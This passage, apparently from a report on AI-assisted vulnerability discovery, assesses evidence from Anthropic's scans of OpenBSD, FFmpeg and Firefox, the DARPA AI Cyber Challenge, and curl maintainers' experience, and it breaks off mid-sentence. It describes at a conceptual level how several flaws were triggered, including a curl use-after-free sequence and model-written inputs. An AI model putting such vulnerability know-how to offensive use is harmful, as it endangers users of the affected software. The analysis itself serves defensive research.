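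The FFmpeg find is stronger evidence of fuzzing's limits than the SQLite find. The SQLite error was new, and the standard fuzzing set-ups had not tested the affected code. In FFmpeg, a change in 2003 introduced the underlying mistake, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. People had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily, and entire research papers deal with fuzzing media libraries. Code coverage did not help fuzzers find either error, because FFmpeg runs the same lines for slice number 3 as for slice number 65,535, and SQLite ran the same line for a valid column as for −1.

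Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg error critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. The OpenBSD error lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is serious for anyone who runs a network, but as described it does not let the attacker take control.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a zero-day makes a better test than a known vulnerability, because a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody had reported. This is mostly right about the individual bug, but the model could still remember the pattern behind it. Even for the bug itself, the argument is slightly too strong, because "unreported" only means that nobody had told the maintainers. A group of attackers had CVE-2025-6965 ready for use before it was reported.

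### How the examples reach the public

Nearly all these accounts come from companies that build the models. Maintainers who fix a bug provide some independent confirmation that it existed, but they usually cannot confirm how the model found it. Heelan, an outside researcher, is the exception. He published his failures along with his success, and his figures make the model look much less capable than the companies' accounts do. The SQLite log, by contrast, does not show how many other starting changes Big Sleep tried without finding a bug.

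The companies also choose which finds to publish. Anthropic selected its three Opus examples from more than 500 vulnerabilities because it believed they showed what language models can do that other tools cannot, so they are poor evidence of what a typical find looks like. Few people would want to read about a routine find such as a missing length check, so published cases probably make fresh inference look more common than it is.

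Disclosure rules further limited which Mythos Preview findings could be described. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when the post appeared, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few. For some of the rest, they published cryptographic hashes of unreleased documents. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to check that it was not written later. This guards against invention after the fact but not against selection, since the company also decides which documents to hash. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, described the material that accompanied the announcement as "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes".

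The most important number missing from these case reports is how many vulnerabilities the models overlooked. Heelan could calculate a success rate because he already knew about one error in the code. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in OpenBSD or FFmpeg, so a thousand runs that produce an impressive find may also have missed a hundred easier ones. To count the misses, somebody has to put errors into the code first and keep a list of them.

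## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: planted and real vulnerabilities

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted errors in this way on a large scale. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source programs without human help.

Forty-two teams competed and seven reached the final. The fullest account is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had the finalists' code and the organisers' database and talked to the teams. Several of these researchers belong to finalist teams, and others to a company that helped run the competition. They therefore have a reason to view the competition favourably, but they also describe at length how the systems failed.

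### How the competition worked

Each finalist team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. Its system then ran for about 143 hours without any intervention from the team. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, the systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and the resources needed to build software. They therefore couldn't look up published vulnerabilities, although their models might have memorized some during training.

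The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 16 tasks, the system had 12 hours to search a whole program for vulnerabilities. In the other 32, it received a recent change to a program and had six hours to find the vulnerabilities the change had introduced.

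To score, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or triggered a sanitizer, not just a written report of the vulnerability. A sanitizer is an automatic checker like the memory alarm described earlier. The input also had to enter through a harness, a small program that passes test data to one part of the project. This is close to Kambhampati's design, with the sanitizer as the outside critic.

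A proof of this kind earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Correctly judging whether somebody else's bug report was right earned up to 1 point, and correctly linking the proof, patch and report for one flaw earned up to 7 more. Most of these values fell by half as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of accurate submissions. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, while one with 40% accuracy lost 13%.

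Patches earned three times as many points as proofs, so the final ranking is a poor guide to which system found the most vulnerabilities. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving vulnerabilities but came sixth overall, partly because of a bug in its code for submitting patches.

### What planting errors gains and costs

The final contained 63 planted vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, taking inspiration from old ones, so that the exact flaws could not have appeared in models' training data. These flaws did not exist before the competition, whereas somebody may already know about a flaw that is merely unreported.

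A few of the 63 flaws, however, were real ones that the organisers found while preparing the tasks or took from unreported fuzzing results. Another task used a July 2013 version of Log4j, a Java logging library, and its flaw is in the same category as Log4Shell, the Log4j vulnerability disclosed in 2021. If the organisers rebuilt Log4Shell for this task, any of the models could have recognised it.

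The main drawback of planting flaws is that people base them on errors they already know. The 63 planted flaws cover 34 categories from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Five of the flaws are the same overflow repeated on different lines of one function in shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship. Even if a system found all 63, the result would be consistent with the looser recall-only claim that models apply known classes of error to new code.

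Planted errors can also be too conspicuous. In a practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, and disguised it with one-letter names and random characters. They wrote in their notes that a system would find it hard to understand. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), by the team that came third in the final, reports that language models flagged it easily. A first check cost $0.004 and a fuller analysis $0.80, and the system then wrote an input that triggered the backdoor. Disguised code attracts attention because it looks different from the rest of the file, which is usually not true of a programmer's accidental mistake.

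### The results and the two sets of percentages

At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 of 59 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15. They also found one real error, in SQLite, which led Google to test that program. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced the results of the final in August 2025. The seven systems together analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43.

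Two pairs of success rates have been reported. At the award ceremony, the programme's manager, Carney, said in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems had found 77% of the 70 planted vulnerabilities (54) and patched 61% (43). The organisers later reviewed their list and decided that it contained only 63 planted vulnerabilities, which raised the rates to 86% and 68% without changing the number found or patched. DARPA also mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 80% of the vulnerabilities they found (43 of 54).

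The improvement from 37% at the semifinal to 86% at the final does not measure progress in language models, because the programs were different, the semifinal ran in a much more restrictive environment, and the teams had another year to work on their systems. Both figures also combine the results of all the competitors. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, counted 28 vulnerabilities for its own system.

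The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. Maintainers had found and fixed one of the 18 at the same time. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java, and wrote three of them without an input that triggered the flaw. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12.

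The real finds on their list look modest. Of the 15 Java flaws, 14 make a program run out of memory or out of space on the call stack, which tracks unfinished function calls. An attacker can usually crash a program this way but not take it over. The ten C flaws are two buffer overflows, four integer overflows (numbers that grow too large for their type), three crashes and a memory leak. All are new instances of well-known classes.

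### Four ways to combine a fuzzer and a model

All seven finalists ran ordinary fuzzers. They differed in what they asked of language models, and there were two main jobs to give them.

A model can help the fuzzer or work without it. Suppose the hotel program requires a valid booking code before it accepts the guest's name. A fuzzer that types random characters will rarely get past the first step. A model can read the source code, work out what a valid booking looks like, and write a short script that produces some. The fuzzer then starts from those and varies the name. When working without a fuzzer, the model reads the source code, lists suspected errors, and writes an input to trigger each one.

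Trail of Bits leaned towards using models to help the fuzzer. Its system, Buttercup, gave two standard fuzzers test cases written by models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if people had split the problem into well-defined steps.

Team Atlanta, the winner, built three bug-finding systems and made them as different as possible so a failure in one would not stop the others. The one for C relied on heavily modified fuzzers and used models only to write and vary inputs. Another gave models a much larger role and let some of them explore the code on their own. The team also worked extensively on traditional program analysis and concluded that "AI alone isn't enough".

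Theori (2025), by contrast, designed its system, RoboDuck, so that it could prove vulnerabilities without fuzzing. It collected reports of suspected vulnerabilities from models that read the code and from Infer, a conventional tool that examines C code without running it. About 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms, so a model scored every report for about a tenth of a cent, and at most the top 20% went to an agent that investigated each one for about 50 cents. For each report that survived, three agents using different models worked in parallel to write an input that triggered the vulnerability, stopping when one of them produced a crash.

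The fourth-placed team, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, put even more weight on models. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 model-based strategies, ten of them for finding vulnerabilities, running on about 100 virtual machines. The system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them real rather than planted, and patched 14. FuzzingBrain's own summary, of the same name, credits the models with nearly all its proofs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* puts the share at about 90%, but that figure is a competitor's best guess from an interview.

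Even in the model-first systems, each method drew on the other's output. Fuzzing Brain and Theori both passed their models' failed inputs to the fuzzer as starting points. Theori sometimes saw the fuzzer use an agent's failed attempt to crash the program before the agent could, and in such cases it is hard to say which of them found the bug. Zhang and colleagues found agents for writing triggering inputs directly in five of the seven systems, although Theori wrote that no other team had models do this.

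### What a plain fuzzer could have found

The competition's logs don't reliably show which part of a system found which vulnerability, because they are incomplete and most systems ran fuzzers, code analysis and models at the same time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a plain fuzzer on the planted vulnerabilities, with 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. They gave it only the harnesses that led to a planted vulnerability, an advantage the competitors didn't have. The table shows their results, with the "Neither found them" row calculated by subtraction.

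| Planted vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain fuzzer could find them | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the teams' systems found them | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found them | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

More than half of the planted vulnerabilities could be found without a language model. The organisers had intended this for several C projects, where the tasks were meant to test patching. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that did the simple things reliably would have finished in the top three.

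The 22 vulnerabilities in the second row matter most. Better fuzzers could explain some of the teams' extra success, but only a few teams had improved theirs by conventional means, while most teams found flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Fuzzing Brain is the clearest case because it added only models to plain fuzzing and still found several of these flaws.

In many of these cases, the flaw was hard to trigger because the input had to take a particular form. A fuzzer that changes a random byte in a compressed file usually breaks the file, so the program rejects it. A model can write a script that assembles the dangerous content and then compresses it. Other flaws required input that matched a text pattern, used a web-address encoding, or met a mathematical condition. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that the team realised early on that, for this reason, giving a Java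 fuzzer more processors would not be enough.

Hints also mattered, since 15 of the 22 came from tasks in which the system saw the code change that introduced the flaw. These changes ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, short enough for a model to read closely in full. The other seven came from searches of whole programs.

The scores by language show the same division of labour. In the table below, both scores count only points for triggering inputs, and the last column is the share of each team's spending that went on model queries.

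| Team (in final order) | Main way of finding flaws | Score in C | Score in Java | Share spent on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Fuzzers and models side by side | 52.6 | 27.0 | 28% |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzers with model-written inputs | 31.0 | 21.3 | 53% |
| Theori | Models first | 22.7 | 31.6 | 36% |
| Fuzzing Brain | Models first | 22.6 | 29.7 | 16% |
| Shellphish | Many techniques of both kinds | 31.4 | 16.5 | 5% |
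| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzers, with some model-written inputs | 49.1 | 21.1 | 3% |
| Lacrosse | Fuzzers, with models in support | 1.5 | 0.0 | 8% |

The two model-first teams did best in Java, where the plain fuzzer found little. In C, where the fuzzer found most of the flaws, they beat only Lacrosse, which crashed. The team 42-b3yond-6ug nearly matched the winner in C after spending about $1,100 on models.

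The C scores are less reliable than the Java scores because systems kept failing. Trail of Bits' system stopped after the third of seven phases, and Theori's stopped after the fourth. Theori's system may also have had a fault that affected its work on Wireshark, which contained 12 of the 40 C flaws. Nearly all the Java flaws came in the first two phases, when most systems were still running, though even then Team Atlanta's system failed on every task from one Java project.

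### What the spending shows

The seven teams spent about $359,000 in the final. About $82,000 (23%) went to 1.9 million language model queries, and the rest went to computing. Given this split, the systems may seem to have relied mostly on brute-force search, with a little help from language models.

Individual teams' spending does not support this. Trail of Bits built its system around fuzzers and spent more than half its money on models, while Fuzzing Brain relied on models for nearly everything and spent 16% on them. Compiling programs and testing inputs account for much of a computing bill, whether a fuzzer or a model generated the inputs. A model query that costs a few cents can also save days of fuzzing.

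Money spent on models can also pay for search, with a model producing the guesses, rather than inference. Theori had three agents attempt the same proof at once and discarded two of them. In one test run on Apache Tika, a Java program that extracts text from files, it spent hundreds of dollars on attempts that included false alarms and flaws that were perhaps impossible to trigger. The 23% shows that the systems could use a lot of machine time per query, but it isn't enough to distinguish guided search from the other explanations.

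DARPA's best-known cost figure, an average of about $152 per task, also needs care. DARPA compares it with the bounties that companies pay for bug reports, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But Carney's slides count any successful proof, patch, judgement of a report, or linked set of these as a task. Dividing the $359,000 total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of distinct flaws would suggest. The count probably includes repeated proofs of the same flaw, since Lacrosse alone produced over 1,200 for one vulnerability. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, even though the seven teams often paid to find the same one. Most of these flaws were not serious, though $5,000 would be cheap for one that was.

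### Which explanation fits

Guided search explains most of the results. An oracle filtered every proof, the systems made a very large number of attempts, and a search without any model could have found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The flaws also belonged to catalogued classes, which made pattern recall easier. Most of the teams that had agents write triggering inputs gave those agents descriptions from the catalogue, so the models did not have to remember the patterns.

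The 22 flaws that the plain fuzzer missed are harder to attribute to either. A path traversal is an input that makes a program open files outside the permitted folder. Someone who knows this still has to work out from the code which sequence of encodings will get one past a particular program's checks. Theori's logs from the practice rounds show how this is done.

One log concerns a real error in FreeRDP, in which subtracting two numbers received over the network can give a result too large for its type. Infer had flagged the line, but its report gave little more than the line's location. Theori had fuzzed the program on many cores for many hours without triggering the error, and its fuzzers had never reached that part of the code without input from a model.

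The agent first asked which harness could reach the line and looked for existing test files to adapt, but found none. It then sent a simple test message. A second agent with a debugger reported that the program had rejected the message early because it lacked an identifier the protocol requires. The first agent added the identifier, tried again, and triggered the error after 40 minutes at a cost of about $4.25.

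All three explanations apply in part. A conventional tool raised the suspicion, the model drew on a public communications standard from its training data, and it corrected its attempts by trial and error. But no document described an attack on this line, and the maintainers fixed the error only after the training data of Theori's model ended. The model had to infer how to get an input through several layers of the program. In other runs, the system spotted the same error but rarely managed to trigger it.

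In a practice round on SQLite, RoboDuck also found two security flaws in the code that handles zip files, again without a fuzzer supplying the inputs. SQLite's developers fixed both in August 2025. Theori chose these logs from over 100 gigabytes, so they show its system at its best. They are still better evidence against the strict recall-only claim than the real flaws from the final, because no one can tell whether a model or a fuzzer found those.

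The systems' failures suggest where inference was not enough. Two flaws in curl, a program for transferring data, required an input that had gone through encryption or a series of bit operations. The models tried to do these calculations without tools and made up the results. Zhang and colleagues think that such cases need tools to check each step, so a tool for calculation might have helped more than better reasoning. The systems also used models from mid-2025 and earlier, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so the seven flaws that nobody found are weak evidence of what newer models would miss.

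No model could score points for a flaw that the checkers could not detect. The Java checkers could detect some attacks that cause no crash, such as opening a forbidden file, but none would have detected the hotel program giving a staff key to someone who claimed to be the night manager.

### The open-sourced systems since the final

All seven teams published their code, and Trail of Bits advertised its system, Buttercup, as something anyone could run on a laptop. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams because each depended on competition infrastructure that no longer existed. They had some interest in describing this problem as severe, because they were introducing a framework to solve it and their group at Georgia Tech overlaps with the winning team.

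After the winning system, Atlantis, was moved to the new framework, it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them of high severity. All eight projects are enrolled in the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, so the bugs had either gone undetected through years of fuzzing or, like the SQLite error that Big Sleep found, were in code that the service was not set up to test. Atlantis also includes several fuzzers, so the total doesn't show how many of the bugs needed a language model to find.

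## Large-scale scanning: counts, costs and duplicate findings

In 2026, companies began scanning large numbers of real programs with systems much simpler than those of the competition finalists. Anthropic's scans that spring used the set-up that found the OpenBSD error. Claude rates each file in a project from 1 to 5, and a separate agent searches each file, starting with the highest-rated. Carlini and colleagues write that a file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet or checks who is logging in gets a 5. Each agent tests suspected errors by running the program in a container cut off from the internet, and either gives up or writes a report with an input that triggers the error.

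Giving each agent its own file lets many work in parallel and makes them less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. A final agent then removes the trivial finds, and human contractors check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

This is guided search by design. The model searches first where it knows bugs tend to occur, and running the program rules out most of the wrong guesses. The model can still make new inferences within a single run, but the total number of finds does not show how often it did.

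### From Firefox to Project Glasswing

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software by early March 2026. The team then turned to Firefox, first asking Claude to rediscover old vulnerabilities in old versions of the code. Claude reproduced a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data, so the team moved to the current version.

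Claude reported its first Firefox bug, a use-after-free, within 20 minutes. While the researchers validated and submitted it, Claude produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. These yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

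Carlini and colleagues later wrote that all 112 reports were true positives, although only about one in five described something that counted as a vulnerability. Both figures can be right, because a memory checker can establish that a program misbehaved but not that the bug is a vulnerability. Most disagreements about scanning totals come from this difference between counting bugs and counting vulnerabilities.

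On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and launched a programme to let defenders use the model before others could. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model to find flaws, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations to help the people who have to deal with them.

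When Anthropic claimed "thousands" of vulnerabilities, contractors had checked 198 reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched Claude's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this pattern held, the remaining finds would include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

The pattern held only in part. A progress report of 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 open-source findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. The two samples are not quite comparable, because the later one contains only findings with high ratings, which reviewers had more scope to lower than to raise. But it is also nine times larger and deserves more weight.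 Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and revised its estimate to nearly 3,900, most of which are projected rather than reviewed.

The partners' results are larger and harder to check. According to Anthropic, about 50 organisations had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

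The best-confirmed large count is Mozilla's, because Mozilla owns the code and accepted and fixed the finds. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, Opus 4.6 had found 22. The twelvefold increase cannot be attributed to the model alone, because Mozilla's team had by then spent two months working around the clock on AI-assisted bug hunting and may have become better at it.

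### Candidates, reports and patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities it finds in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded an early version on a security mailing list and pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to the maintainers, not made public. The table compares that version with the one from early November. The earlier column includes some figures from Anthropic's May report, and the later column also includes vulnerabilities found by other Claude models.

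| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 (71%) | 3,225 (63%) |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, so the first row includes untested guesses. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. But a confirmed candidate may already have been reported by someone else, or may be one that the maintainers will probably never fix, for instance because normal use doesn't reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

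Candidate vulnerabilities have accumulated much faster than people can report and patch them. Between the two dates, the list of candidates grew by about 91 a day, while reports to maintainers grew by about 21 a day and known patches by about three.

In April, Carlini and colleagues said contractors were checking every report before it went out. By November, nearly two-thirds of reports had gone out without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the unchecked findings.

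The small number of patches made some observers suspicious. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, compared the dashboard with public records in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Nearly three weeks after the launch, he found details of only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published advisories. Ten finds had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without any details appearing.

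Anthropic's May report gave three reasons for the low number of known patches. Most of the 90-day periods were still running, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked the company to slow down. The first reason is weaker now. Even if all 629 patches known in November had repaired flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those 1,596 reports would still have no known patch. The other two reasons may explain much of the remaining gap, and neither implies that the flaws are not real. But outsiders cannot examine an unpatched flaw, and a hash on the dashboard proves only that a document existed by a certain date.

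The vulnerabilities Anthropic has made public show what kinds of error the scans find. The November dashboard lists 95 public CVE records. In 65 of them, the program reads or writes outside its permitted memory or uses memory it has already released. A memory checker detects these familiar kinds of error.

About a quarter of the records are errors that such a checker would miss. One let an outsider bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and become an administrator. Another, in wolfSSL, a library that protects connections on billions of devices, let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An agent could have found both by search if it wrote its own check, such as a script that tries to log in without a password. Both errors are new instances of known classes, so they count only against the strict recall-only claim.

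### The same finds from the maintainers' side

Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost 30 years, has published the most detailed account of receiving these reports. The competition's finalists had trouble with curl, which is a useful test case because it is small, at about 176,000 lines, and its developers and outside auditors have searched it for errors for decades.

During 2025, people sent curl so many worthless AI-written reports that the project ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that the junk had disappeared, although nearly every reporter now used AI. Reports were coming in at twice the 2025 rate, and the project was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the junk arrived. When he asked other maintainers on social media whether they saw the same trend, people from the Linux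 kernel, Firefox, Python and about two dozen other projects said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who were receiving many reports were probably more likely to reply.

Some of the earlier AI reports had been good as well. By its own count, AISLE, which sells automated vulnerability analysis, had a system that was credited with 24 changes to curl's code and five vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in the months before the reward scheme closed. Stenberg's account is broadly consistent with this. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he estimates that AISLE and two other AI tools, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of which fixed vulnerabilities.

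Other AI tools had already searched curl's code before Mythos Preview did. Somebody with access to the model scanned the code and sent Stenberg a report on 6 May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the remaining three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the model was at most slightly better than its predecessors and that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing". He also wrote that AI tools in general are significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser.

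He acknowledged that one scan of one much-searched program is not enough to rank models. Anthropic's later work on curl had a more serious result. On 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported an error that the company's new OSS Scanner had found. When curl uploads a file, a malicious server can pause the upload, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer. The application discards its record of the transfer, but curl keeps a pointer to where the record was. As curl closes down, new data from the server can land in that place, and curl may run it as a program. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg calls this one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. It was the first the project had rated "high" since 2023. A crash is more likely than a takeover, which he thinks would be extremely difficult because the upload must be the right size and the computer's memory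 must be arranged in a particular way.

Use-after-free errors are as old as the C language, but years of fuzzing and several AI tools had missed this one in curl, unless a recent change had introduced it. Whatever pattern the scanner recognised, it also had to work out a sequence of pauses, replies and cancellations that would make curl use memory it had already freed.

In November, curl's maintainers received a much more typical batch from the same scanner. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which they sorted as follows:

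| The curl team's verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

About 91% of the reports (41 of 45) described a real problem, and 11% described a vulnerability. The first figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, and the second is far below it. This does not mean that only 11% of the dashboard's finds matter, because Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of the 45 as low-severity and curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. But two honest people could report success rates of 91% and 11% for the same batch, so a confirmation rate means little unless readers know who confirmed the reports and whether they were confirming a real problem or a vulnerability.

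Stenberg complains that many AI finds depend on odd sequences of options that no real application would use. Reviewing them is a poor use of maintainers' time, but they are mild evidence about how the models work, because nobody had documented those sequences as attacks and often nobody had ever run them. A model can find such a sequence by trying combinations or by reasoning about how two options interact, and the finished report looks the same either way.

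Even a correct report takes work, because the team has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity, write a fix, find when the error entered the code and draft a public notice. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his hours. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October, they have handled all but the most serious flaws in public so that more people can help, although this also gives attackers more time to exploit them.

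### The price of a find

Anthropic's scan of OpenBSD is the best-documented example of what such a search costs. Carlini and colleagues made about 1,000 runs for a total of under $20,000, an average of at most about $20 a run. The run that found the TCP error cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand, so finding the error meant paying for the whole search, which cost about 400 times as much.

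The same $20,000 also produced several dozen other findings. Assuming there were 40 others, each finding cost less than $500, compared with about $5,000 for each distinct flaw in the DARPA final. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the DARPA figure also covers patching and seven teams searching the same code. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who check the results.

An attacker could pay less than a defender, who has to pay for the whole search. If the 40 finds were spread evenly over the 1,000 runs, the first would appear after about 25 runs, at a cost of $500, and an attacker who needs only one flaw could stop there. But most finds are minor, and an attacker who wants the most serious one might have to pay for nearly the whole search.

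Researchers have studied how much more a bigger budget would find with fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two standard fuzzers on almost 300 programs and found that each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required exponentially more machines. Twice as many machines, however, found the same vulnerabilities in half the time.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a program has several bugs, and a random input triggers the first once in 1,000 tries, the second once in 10,000, the third once in 100,000, and so on. A fuzzer needs about 1,000 inputs to find the first bug and ten times as many for each one after that. With ten times the machines, it finds the same bugs in a tenth of the time, but it finds only one more bug if it runs for the original time.

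Böhme and Falk recorded ordinary fuzzing runs and then shortened the times, rather than actually using thousands of machines. An hour on one machine stood for half an hour on two. Their vulnerability counts come from 25 programs with one known flaw each, while most of their other data measure how much of the code the fuzzer reached. Their rule fitted those data very closely, but the data cover only fuzzers.

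Language models change the odds for particular bugs. Random numbers would almost never have triggered the OpenBSD error, while Claude found it within 1,000 runs. The models' attempts may still follow a similar curve, with some bugs turning up in one run out of ten and others in one out of 100,000. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model on the same version of a program and count the distinct bugs found after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. Anthropic published only the final total for OpenBSD. For the video library FFmpeg, it reported several hundred runs and a cost of about $10,000, but no total.

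In a related test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels, and the newer Mythos Preview produced 595. Because each model had only one run per entry point, the test cannot show whether Opus would have caught up with more runs.

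curl's history gives a rough idea of the curve for one program. The first AI tools led to hundreds of fixes and the Mythos scan in May to about 20 bugs, and Stenberg observed that new bugs were becoming harder to find. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code in cooperation with OpenAI. He found 22 issues, of which the project had confirmed one as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. So far, this resembles the fuzzing curve.

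Later counts show that curl still had bugs for AI tools to find in late 2026. In late May, 12 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and by mid-June there were 18. The October release fixed 22, including the serious one, and the November scan found 41 real problems and 23 more suspected bugs that the team had not yet examined. These figures cannot establish a general rule, because the models, budgets, number of people searching and code all changed over those months.

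### Finding the same error twice

Independent searchers often report the same error. Stenberg noticed that curl was receiving duplicate reports so detailed that he did not think people could have written them. According to Garrity, AISLE found and fixed a vulnerability in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. He also found several entries on Anthropic's dashboard where the bug was patched before it was reported. Anthropic's scans also duplicated each other. The company's total of reported flaws fell from October to November, largely because it had found that many entries were duplicates.

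Easy targets are enough to explain a good deal of the overlap between two models' findings, so duplicates don't by themselves show pattern recall. Models that have learned from the same published examples should notice and overlook the same mistakes, but Böhme and Falk's results imply that fuzzers, which have learned no examples, would produce duplicates too. In the example with the bugs of increasing difficulty, any two fuzzers with a modest budget would both report the first two bugs and neither would report the fifth.

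Researchers also start from the same hints. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, an "army" of researchers feeds them to AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. This method, called variant analysis, also produced Big Sleep's first find. Because many people start from the same announcement on the same day, they would probably find the same bugs even if their models had learned from entirely different data.

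Shared patterns very likely contribute as well, but a list of duplicate findings doesn't show how much. Comparing errors that are equally hard to trigger would help. If the findings of two companies' models overlapped on these errors much more than either model's findings overlapped with those of a fuzzer or a human auditor, common training would be the natural explanation.

Overlap has another use. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team finds 30 errors in a program, another finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The first team caught half of what the second team found, so it probably caught about half of everything, which puts the total at 60. The formula is:

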